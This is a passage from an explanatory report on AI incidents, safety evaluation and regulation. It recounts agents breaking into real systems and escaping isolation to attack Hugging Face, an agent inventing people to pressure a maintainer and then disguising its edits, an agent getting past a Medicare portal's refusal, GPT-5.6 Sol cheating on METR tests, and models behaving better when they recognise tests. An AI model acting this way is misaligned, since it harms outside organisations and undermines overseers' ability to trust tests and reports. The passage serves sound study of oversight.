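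The safeguards OpenAI uses for its public products were not running either. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, the ordinary ChatGPT set-up reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. These figures may overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI ran the checks itself, once it knew what to look for, and had tuned a monitor to find this kind of behaviour.

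The outside researchers can't settle that question. They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on what the agents did from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover the earlier training, the company's own investigation or its plans for improvement. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say where it removed anything important. Their work therefore gives independent support to the account of what the agents did, but OpenAI is the only source for what its staff missed.

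### Tests that reached real organisations

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations, three in total.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access and instructed them to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into another machine. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, the models did have internet access. When they came across real systems, they treated those systems as part of the exercise.

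The three models involved reacted differently as evidence mounted that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.
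- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic has reason to prefer that description, since its model broke into other people's systems, but some outside evidence supports it. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another Irregular test that was also connected to the internet by mistake. In that test, an OpenAI model attacked a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target. Models from two companies made the same kind of error in tests by the same contractor, so the test environment is an obvious possible cause.

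The set-up can't explain why one model stopped and another didn't, though. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but admits that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge in simulated networks. To measure everything the models could do, AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations.

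| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless.

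The model seems to matter a good deal here, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI also made mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, and nobody was monitoring the tests live. Yet agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed to succeed. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

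### A question about medical spending

All of those agents had instructions to hack something. Another agent entered an Australian government website during an internal OpenAI test in which its task was to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health research agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June, Australian time.

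The portal refused to give the agent some information, and the agent got around the refusal. It saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

The damage was small, but this is probably the best evidence that agents can overstep during everyday work. A supervisor who read the task beforehand would have had no particular reason to worry about hacking. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so this isn't evidence about a product on sale.

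Human oversights and delays prolonged the problem. The government hadn't noticed a weakness in the portal, which was an old system. OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, but only reported it on 10 September, in an email to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Government staff read the email about 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The weakness therefore stayed open for 88 days after the breach, 83 of them before OpenAI sent its email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the last month before the email "validating and investigating the facts".

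### Eight cases side by side

The table covers the cases above in which a person or an agent affected others outside an experiment. The second row is the Indonesian dating scam, and the last is the OpenAI model's attack on a website in Irregular's test.

| Case | Did a person intend the harm? | Which human arrangement failed? | What did the system do that nobody expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Yes | Account checks caught the spies only after some break-ins | Invented results, which hindered the spies |
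| Dating scam | Yes | OpenAI banned the accounts after people had lost money | Nothing that OpenAI reported |
| GPT-4o update | No | OpenAI relied too much on short-term feedback | Praised dangerous decisions |
| Hugging Face | No | Staff did not pass on early warnings, and the usual monitors were off | Isolated agents organised a joint attack |
| Anthropic's three incidents | No | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access | Two models carried on despite signs that the targets were real |
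| AISI's tests | No | AISI allowed open internet access without live monitoring | Invented people to deceive a real maintainer |
| Medicare portal | No | OpenAI left off its usual safeguards, and the government missed the breach | Broke in while researching public spending |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | No | Irregular left the test connected to the internet | Mistook a real website for its target |

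A case needs both explanations if a reasonable change on either side would probably have prevented or greatly reduced the harm. Five of the eight cases meet that test: the GPT-4o update, Hugging Face, Anthropic's incidents, AISI's tests and the Medicare portal. In the other three, people's behaviour explains most of what happened. GTG-1002 is borderline, because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work and the attackers fooled it. If that counts as a failure of the model, the total is six.

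No incident in the table seems to be the system's fault alone, because in hindsight an investigator can always find a permission that someone should have withheld or a warning that someone should have read. Finding something surprising in what an AI system did is almost as easy. ASD (2026), a notice from Australia's cyber security agency, mentions both kinds of cause in one passage: a model's tendency to find shortcuts, and people's ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced limits.

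Judging by the public damage, people deliberately misusing AI have probably done more harm so far than agents acting on their own. The dating scam alone may have claimed hundreds of victims a month, while the agents mostly obtained credentials and small amounts of data. But agents have also caused harm outside tests. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) collects press reports of an agent deleting customers' files and entire databases, much as Replit's agent did a year earlier. The summary is AI-generated and gives no reliable total.

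### Why the shares don't add up to 100%

Comparisons are more useful than single cases for judging how much users and systems each contribute to harm. AISI's figures suggest that changing the model in the same set-up can make a big difference, and OpenAI's 100-fold reduction suggests that changing the set-up around the same model can too.

When the two work together like this, the harm has no fixed division between them. Imagine the following numbers of serious incidents per million runs:

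| | Loose controls | Tight controls |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 100 | 1 |
| Better model | 10 | 0.1 |

A company that starts with the current model and loose controls would prevent 90% of its incidents by improving the model, or 99% by tightening the controls. These figures add up to more than 100% because most incidents require both a badly behaved model and loose controls, so fixing either one is enough to prevent them. Arguing over whether models cause 90% of the harm or controls cause 99% would therefore be pointless.

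The benefit of each measure also depends on what the company has already done. The better model prevents 90 incidents per million runs when controls are loose, but only 0.9 when they are tight. Tightening controls likewise prevents more incidents when the model is worse, so a safety team that has neglected one side for years will usually find its easiest improvements there.

This example assumes that the controls work equally well with any model. The Hugging Face agents got past their isolation by finding previously unknown flaws, and a less capable model would have stayed inside. So the same controls can become less effective when a company installs a more capable model. Better behaviour in the model then helps more than the table shows, because the model also tries to defeat the controls less often.

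### What incident counts leave out

The number of known incidents depends partly on how hard people look for them. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that nobody might have discovered the Medicare breach if the company hadn't reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing old records and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The public knows the details of only a few of these. A sharp rise in reported incidents in late 2026 could therefore reflect increased searching as much as any change in how agents behave.

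Companies also decide what to publish. From mid-May, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language programming wiki, where, according to Fortune (2026), they swapped tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI knew about this for weeks before journalists revealed it. The company said it had kept quiet because the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). It also said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

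Misuse is no easier to count. A company can monitor its users' accounts, but not a fraudster who runs a downloaded model on his own computer. Many victims never learn that a language model wrote the messages that deceived them.

In some lists, the share of harm due to misuse depends on which incidents are included. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had 44 entries, all of them cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its users' intentions, so its share of misuse is 0%. OpenAI's February 2026 report on fraud and influence campaigns is about misuse, so its share is close to 100%. Labels can be just as arbitrary. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes Anthropic's case to a malfunction of the models caused by a misconfigured test, which could be counted as harm that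 started with either the users or the systems.

Most of the agent incidents also happened in conditions that few customers will create. The tests involved hacking, some of the tasks were impossible or seemed so, and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in one run in 12. These rates differ largely because the two organisations gave their agents different tasks and access and counted different things. Multiplying either rate by the number of times people use AI each day would give a meaningless answer. Ordinary use could still produce more incidents in total, since there is so much more of it.

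The biggest problem is that a record of past incidents can miss rare, severe harms. Suppose fraudsters use AI in 10,000 scams a year, each costing the victim £1,000, and that each year there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster costing £1 billion. Both have an expected cost of £10 million a year. Yet in 99 years out of 100, the record would contain 10,000 scams and no disasters, and anyone who relied on it would attribute all the harm to fraud. The disaster might start with a user who deliberately causes an epidemic or with an AI agent that nobody can stop, so this problem doesn't favour either strategy.

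Three years without a disaster is also weak evidence that the risk is low. By the conventional 95% standard, it rules out only a yearly chance above about 63%, since even at that level there would be about a 5% chance of three years without a disaster (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). There are good reasons to think the true chance is far lower, but they come from knowledge of what AI systems can do and how well people guard against it, and the three-year record adds very little to them.

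## What each strategy asks of evaluation

Most of what people know about what AI systems can do, and how well safeguards work, comes from tests. The two strategies call for different tests. Suppose a medical practice wants an agent to read patients' messages, give advice and book appointments. Someone who wants predictable AI would ask which messages the agent will get wrong, while someone who wants to manage use would assume it will get some wrong and ask what happens to the patients who sent them.

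| | Making the agent predictable | Managing its use |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators measure | Consistency, robustness, calibration, and how well a forecast picks out the wrong answers | How many errors staff catch, how fast they can stop the agent, and which actions its permissions block |
| What they miss | What patients do with the advice | Failures that nobody thought to include in the trial |

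### Wrong medical advice at three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) divides safety tests into three layers, each covering more of the context than the last.

*Capability* tests examine the model or its components alone. For example, an evaluator might give the medical agent 1,000 old messages and have doctors mark its advice. A score of 97% would be worth knowing, but someone chose those messages because they contained enough information for doctors to mark the advice.

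*Human interaction* tests examine what happens when people use the system. A patient with chest pain may call it indigestion, or stop reading before the advice to call an ambulance. Suppose 80% of patients mention everything that matters, the agent is right for 97% of those and wrong for everyone else, and 90% of the people who get good advice follow it. Then only about 70% of patients would do the right thing (0.8 × 0.97 × 0.9). Improving the agent from 97% to 99% would add about one percentage point, while using a form to collect missing symptoms, if it raised the 80% to 95%, would add 13. A capability test would not show that the form was needed. The earlier trial, in which a language model alone outscored the doctors who were using it, shows that a system can do better on its own than people do with it.

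*Systemic impact* tests assess effects on institutions and society. If the agent sends an extra 2% of patients to hospital as a precaution, each decision may be defensible, but across 5 million patients that adds 100,000 hospital visits. Evaluators can try to forecast such effects or release the system in stages. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the direct effects may be unknown until after release.

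At every layer, evaluators have to turn a vague harm into something they can count, and the measure they choose can be a poor one. Weidinger and colleagues mention a test for stereotypes that included the harmless word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon". An evaluator who counted only the medical answers doctors approved of might reward an agent that told everyone to see a doctor.

Some harms also take months to develop. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* argues that tests of single replies can't detect these harms and are wrongly designed as if all users were alike. A patient who asks the agent about every ache might gradually stop trusting her own judgement, even though each reply would pass a test. The paper recommends studying real conversation logs, running experiments with people and simulating users. Such research on how people use AI can also improve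 tests of the model alone, because once an experiment has linked a certain kind of reply to a harm, evaluators can test models for that kind of reply with little effort.

### Where the testing effort goes

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published up to December 2023. Most examined a model's output in isolation. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, gives the shares as 85.6% for capability, 5.3% for human interaction and 9.1% for systemic impact in *The Growing Importance of AI Evaluation in Addressing Security Risks*. Researchers have since run large experiments with people, including the uplift trial in biology, so the share for human interaction may have risen.

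A newer review, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), doesn't settle that. It examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It scored each for detail on seven topics, such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a full account. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the outside studies came from searches for these topics, while developers scored zero for every topic they left out. The review also excluded effects that depend on how people use a model, since developers often lack the knowledge to test for them.

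The interviews help explain the developers' low scores. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, if they affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us".

The imbalance between layers matters because different tests protect different people. In the incidents studied by *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), users were harmed most often by a model making things up, which a capability test can detect. Most reported incidents, however, harmed people who weren't using the system, most often through someone else's malicious, undisclosed or unwelcome use. The review concludes that tests of human interaction are necessary to protect these people, but probably not enough. If researchers neglect such tests, non-users will be most at risk.

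### Upstream and downstream

Safety engineers had been testing machines in the settings where they are used for decades before language models. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety concerns general models before anyone has chosen a use for them. An upstream evaluator might ask whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack.

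As Dobbe recommends, downstream work starts from a hazard, such as a patient with a heart attack staying at home. Engineers trace what could cause it. The agent might misread the message, the message might wait in a queue all weekend, or the practice might have an old phone number. They also go through the parts one by one and work out what would happen if each failed. Then they add safeguards until no single failure can cause the hazard. The results go into a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for one application in one environment.

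McDermid and colleagues think this depends heavily on context. In a care home, a humanoid robot may need a limit on how hard it can press against a frail person. In a factory, the priority may be letting maintenance staff switch it off before they approach. Even for an electric car motor, they found the analysis difficult without knowing the use, because one car has a motor on each wheel and another has a single motor on the rear axle. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

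That is a strong argument against calling a model safe on upstream evidence alone, but downstream evaluators also need upstream results. They need to see the design, which a medical practice that rents a model through a website can't do. The practice also couldn't sensibly test whether the model cheats or can break out of its test environment, so the developer has to supply both the design details and the results of those tests.

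Engineers also look for *common mode failures*, in which several parts fail in the same way at the same time. If three safety filters each miss 1% of dangerous replies, all three together miss only one in a million when their errors are independent, but could miss as many as one in 100 when they run on the same model and have the same blind spots. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall but only about 5% of those that the automatic classifier missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to recognize too. Evaluators should therefore test safeguards together rather than multiply their separate scores.

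### Red teaming as early warning

In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a system do something harmful. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think a red team should find out how much attackers can now do with the best models, rather than whether people can misuse a model, because they always can. This would give defenders time to prepare. For phishing, the team would build the whole attack, not just the email. The findings would go mainly to people who run defences outside the model.

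Narayanan and Kapoor also want outsiders to lead this work. A developer that finds a dangerous reply can train the model not to give it. But a developer that builds a powerful hacking tool around its own model may have no way to stop others from doing the same, and would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. That gives developers a reason not to look for such uses. Outsiders can have biases too, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the early evidence on biological risks came from groups with a few like-minded funders.

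By 2026 developers were testing their systems much more thoroughly than this argument suggests. OpenAI was giving agents hundreds of hacking tasks, so the tests were creating much of the danger. Having outsiders run the tests doesn't solve that problem, because AISI's agents also took unauthorised actions.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes testing the whole system throughout its development, as well as the model. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a team doing this might have asked whether supposedly isolated agents could leave each other messages. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends that red teams prioritize clear product safety specifications over abstract ethical principles. Unlike "Act responsibly", a rule such as "Never tell a patient with crushing chest pain to wait until Monday" is specific enough for a tester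 to try to break.

### Failures too rare to show up

A clean test record limits how often a system is likely to fail, but not very tightly. If an agent fails in a share *p* of uses, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give it a 5% chance of passing them all is roughly

*p* = 3/*n*.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. An agent at that limit would still fail 10,000 times in 10 million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

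The tests must also be independent. Suppose she ran 100 messages 30 times each. The leading agents mostly fail the same tasks every time, so she would learn little about other messages from the repeats. In the worst case, her 3,000 runs would count as only 100 tests, and the limit would be 3%.

The limit also applies only to messages like the ones she tested, so it doesn't cover a user who searches for a failure. Suppose one wording in 100,000 always makes the medical agent reveal another patient's records. A random sample of 3,000 messages has only a 3% chance of including it. But an attacker can keep changing his wording until he finds it, then use it repeatedly and share it. For misuse, it is more informative to report how many hours a skilled attacker needed to cause a failure.

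Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small sample. An ordinary test records whether the model gave a harmful reply. They estimated how *likely* each request was to produce one, even when the model had refused. They then measured how the risk of the worst request grows as the sample gets larger. If *Q*(*n*) is the chance of a harmful reply to the riskiest of *n* requests, they found that roughly

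log(1/*Q*(*n*)) = *c* / *n*ᵏ,

where *c* and *k* come from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A developer could predict this without having observed any harmful replies.

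The researchers tried the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using several Claude models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid a shutdown.

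This is good evidence that developers can predict some rare failures, but like the simple limit, the method assumes that requests after release will resemble those in the test and that attackers won't adapt. Most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues also measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which a developer can calculate with little computation from the model's word probabilities. There is no such shortcut for calculating the chance that an agent will delete a database after 200 steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates small probabilities by sampling a model's internal activity, and its results could be used in forecasts like these. An outside tester would need access to that activity to use this method.

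### When the system spoils the test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training designed to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The models broke rules less often afterwards, but they also recognised tests more often, and they behaved better when they recognised one. Some of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests.

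Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in the runs it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.2%, and if a later version recognises 99%, they will measure 0.01%. The measured rate will have fallen by 95% with no change in the model's behaviour in real use.

Awareness of testing can also make a model behave worse, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers it mistook for part of a simulation. An evaluator who knows only that a model is thinking about tests can't tell whether the result makes the model look better or worse than it is. Comparing test results with monitored real use would help, as would building tests from real past work.

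A system can also spoil a test by cheating. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would take. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

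| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper end of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied.

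How to score cheating depends on what the evaluation is for. A customer who wants working software should count an answer the model got by cheating as a failure. Someone who wants to know what a hacker could do with the model should be wary of that rule, because finding a flaw in the test takes the skill they are worried about. For anyone deciding whether to trust the model with live systems, the rate of cheating is probably more useful than any of the time horizons.

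METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect. OpenAI had noticed and reported other misconduct by the model, which suggested that it would notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to hide its misconduct. This is reasonable, but it means that good and bad results are both hard to interpret without extensive access to the company's internal systems, which outside testers don't usually get before a release. The reassurance also looks weaker now, because OpenAI's staff failed to pass on warnings before the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later.

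METR's independence had limits, because a confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff the right to review and approve the post. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### A test plan for one agent

For the medical practice's agent, a plan that combined the two strategies might look like this:

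1. Define failure. Doctors list the outcomes the practice must prevent, and decide before testing how to score an agent that reaches the right answer by breaking a rule.
2. Get the developer's results. The practice asks for evidence on cheating, awareness of tests and rare harmful behaviour, preferably with an outside group's check.
3. Test the agent alone. It answers 3,000 different past messages, some of them several times and in other words. Doctors mark the answers and see whether the agent's confidence, or a separate assessor, picks out the bad ones. If none is dangerous, the rate is probably below 0.1%. At 50,000 messages a year, that still allows 50 dangerous replies.
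4. Replace the agent with a saboteur. Testers write a program that gives dangerous advice and tries to open other patients' records, and run it on a copy of the practice's system with invented patients. They count how much gets past the permissions, filters and staff *together*. This works without anyone predicting how the real agent will fail.
5. Bring in attackers. An outside red team gets 100 hours, and reports how long each successful attack took and which defence would have stopped it.
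6. Try it with patients. Several hundred volunteers use either the agent or the usual phone line, chosen at random, while a doctor checks every reply before it goes out. Researchers record what the patients then do, including those who write very little or speak English as a second language.
7. Release it slowly. The agent starts with 1% of messages. Staff count near misses, such as a filter stopping a bad reply, because these are common enough to show a trend long before a patient comes to harm. The local hospital reports any change in emergency visits.

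The developer will probably replace the model within months. The practice would then have to repeat the tests of the agent's answers and the trial with patients, since a new model may make different mistakes and sound more convincing when it makes them. The saboteur's results would stay valid for longer, unless the new model could find a way around the permissions that the saboteur had missed.

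## What each strategy asks of law and company policy

The two strategies assign different responsibilities to developers, users, the state and *deployers*, the organisations that put an AI system into use. Few medical practices would spend months testing an agent before using it unless a regulator or an insurer required it.

| | Managing use | Making AI predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Check who gets access to dangerous abilities, and watch accounts for misuse | Test models, publish their limits, and hold back those that behave too unpredictably |
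| Deployer | Restrict permissions, train overseers and keep backups | Use the system only for the kinds of work it has done well in tests |
| User | Obey the law, and check important answers | Report failures |
| State | Prosecute misuse, and strengthen targets such as hospitals and power grids | Set safety standards, and block systems that don't meet them |

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act draws on both columns. Article 14 deals with high-risk systems, which include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI in products such as medical devices. Developers have to design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. She must be able to:

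- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is mostly a way of managing use, but people can understand a system's limits only if its failures follow some pattern. Article 15 therefore matters too, because it requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust.

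Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them. They must also reduce any risks to society at large, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties apply regardless of what people later use the model for.

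The duties in Article 55, which cover the most capable models, began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, order a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Many of the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to start on the same day. As of December 2026, the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

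Even when Article 14 takes effect, it won't cover many of the agents that have caused trouble. Software development isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the article wouldn't normally apply to a coding agent like Replit's.

Article 55 may miss some dangerous behaviour that occurs before a model's release. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how it follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework's risk process covers released models, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where the danger comes from a model getting round oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal were running in internal tests, so whether the process covers such agents depends on how OpenAI interprets that exception.

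### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, published in 2022, he argued that such rules can legitimise flawed systems:

1. The policies let an agency use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it.
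2. Research suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them.
3. The overseer therefore leaves the algorithm's flaws in place, but her presence makes the algorithm look acceptable.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame her.

Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review both before the agency started using the algorithm.

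The evidence on human supervisors has become stronger since Green wrote. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, though they had the authority to refuse and a button for doing so. Article 14 also calls for awareness of automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily protect people from it.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that overseers are unreliable. In a 2023 article on the AI Act, he proposed that institutions should build in distrust of overseers, much as democracies do with officials. Overseers might serve for limited periods, decide in groups and have to justify their decisions. These measures could help a welfare office that decides a few hundred cases a week, but they wouldn't help much with an agent that asks for permission every few seconds.

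Defenders of Article 14 can also point out that it requires *effective* oversight, and that the act has separate rules on accuracy, data and risk management, so a person's presence doesn't excuse a bad system. This is a good defense if regulators test whether the oversight works. For example, they could plant known errors in a hospital's system, then count how many the staff catch and how many correct answers the staff change to wrong ones. If inspectors only check whether someone has the job of overseer, Green's criticism applies in full.

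Some people want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. A person refused asylum may reasonably want to put her case to an official who can change the result. But an official who approves whatever the algorithm recommends doesn't give her that chance.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

The main dispute about misuse is whether governments should try to keep most people from getting AI with dangerous abilities. *Nonproliferation* policies limit who can get powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips, licences for developers, or bans on models that anyone can download. *Resilience* is society's ability to absorb, limit and recover from harm, whatever caused it.

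In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly intrusive controls. Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation makes society fragile. A country that relies on a few companies to keep their models secure has little protection if one is stolen. If most products use the same few models, one flaw can expose them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

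They would rather have governments pay for early-warning systems, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and help defenders adopt AI. They expect these measures to be useful however AI develops. More cautiously, they also favour competition and freely downloadable models, though they concede these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

In a Knight First Amendment Institute blog post replying to Thompson's argument for extraordinary regulation, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Each feature means the measure needs stronger justification, but none rules it out. They consider chip export controls modest and are not very worried about voluntary testing before release. They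 object much more strongly to requiring a licence for every new model.

They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, which inspectors can track to control nuclear weapons, and that adversaries can match the best AI models within months. This argument is convincing for finished models, which anyone can copy, but weaker for training, because the chips for the largest training runs are expensive and hard to make.

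Their historical example is encryption. The US government tried to restrict it, partly to stop criminals from hiding their messages, but later gave up. Encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. But encryption mostly protects the people who use it, unlike instructions for making a virus spread more easily.

The best case for restricting access rests on what governments can undo:

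1. A company can always release a model later, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.
2. Some defences take years to build, such as stockpiles of protective equipment or new computer systems for hospitals.
3. With a weapon that spreads by itself, one successful attacker may be enough.
4. So it is safer to delay access until the defences are ready, even if the delay is short and imperfect.

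Even a few months' delay can help a lot if defenders use the time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have a flaw that a new model can find, and half of those still exposed repair it every two months. After six months, only 125 are exposed. If no one pays for the repairs, all 1,000 still are.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might help in the short run, so both sides could agree to give defenders a new model first. The two sides disagree more about what to do when a government is bad at building resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government has done little of the work they recommend. Anyone who expects that to continue has a reason to prefer restrictions, because regulating a few companies is easier than modernising thousands of hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions will keep growing, and they ask supporters where they would stop. One reasonable answer would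 be to restrict only models that give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons and to let each restriction expire unless lawmakers renew it.

Restrictions seem most justified for biology, where nobody can repair the target as quickly as a programmer repairs software. They are harder to justify for hacking, because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers.

### Thresholds that rise with autonomy

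Neither policy does much about an agent that deletes a customer's data by mistake. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before moving from a trial to live work. They compare this to certifying an aircraft before it enters service. The requirements would be stricter for agents that act alone than for those whose work a person approves first.

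They don't propose specific numbers, and the right ones depend on the job. A customer-service agent might have to meet a threshold for consistency, so that two customers with the same complaint get the same refund. A coding agent might face a stricter limit on destructive commands.

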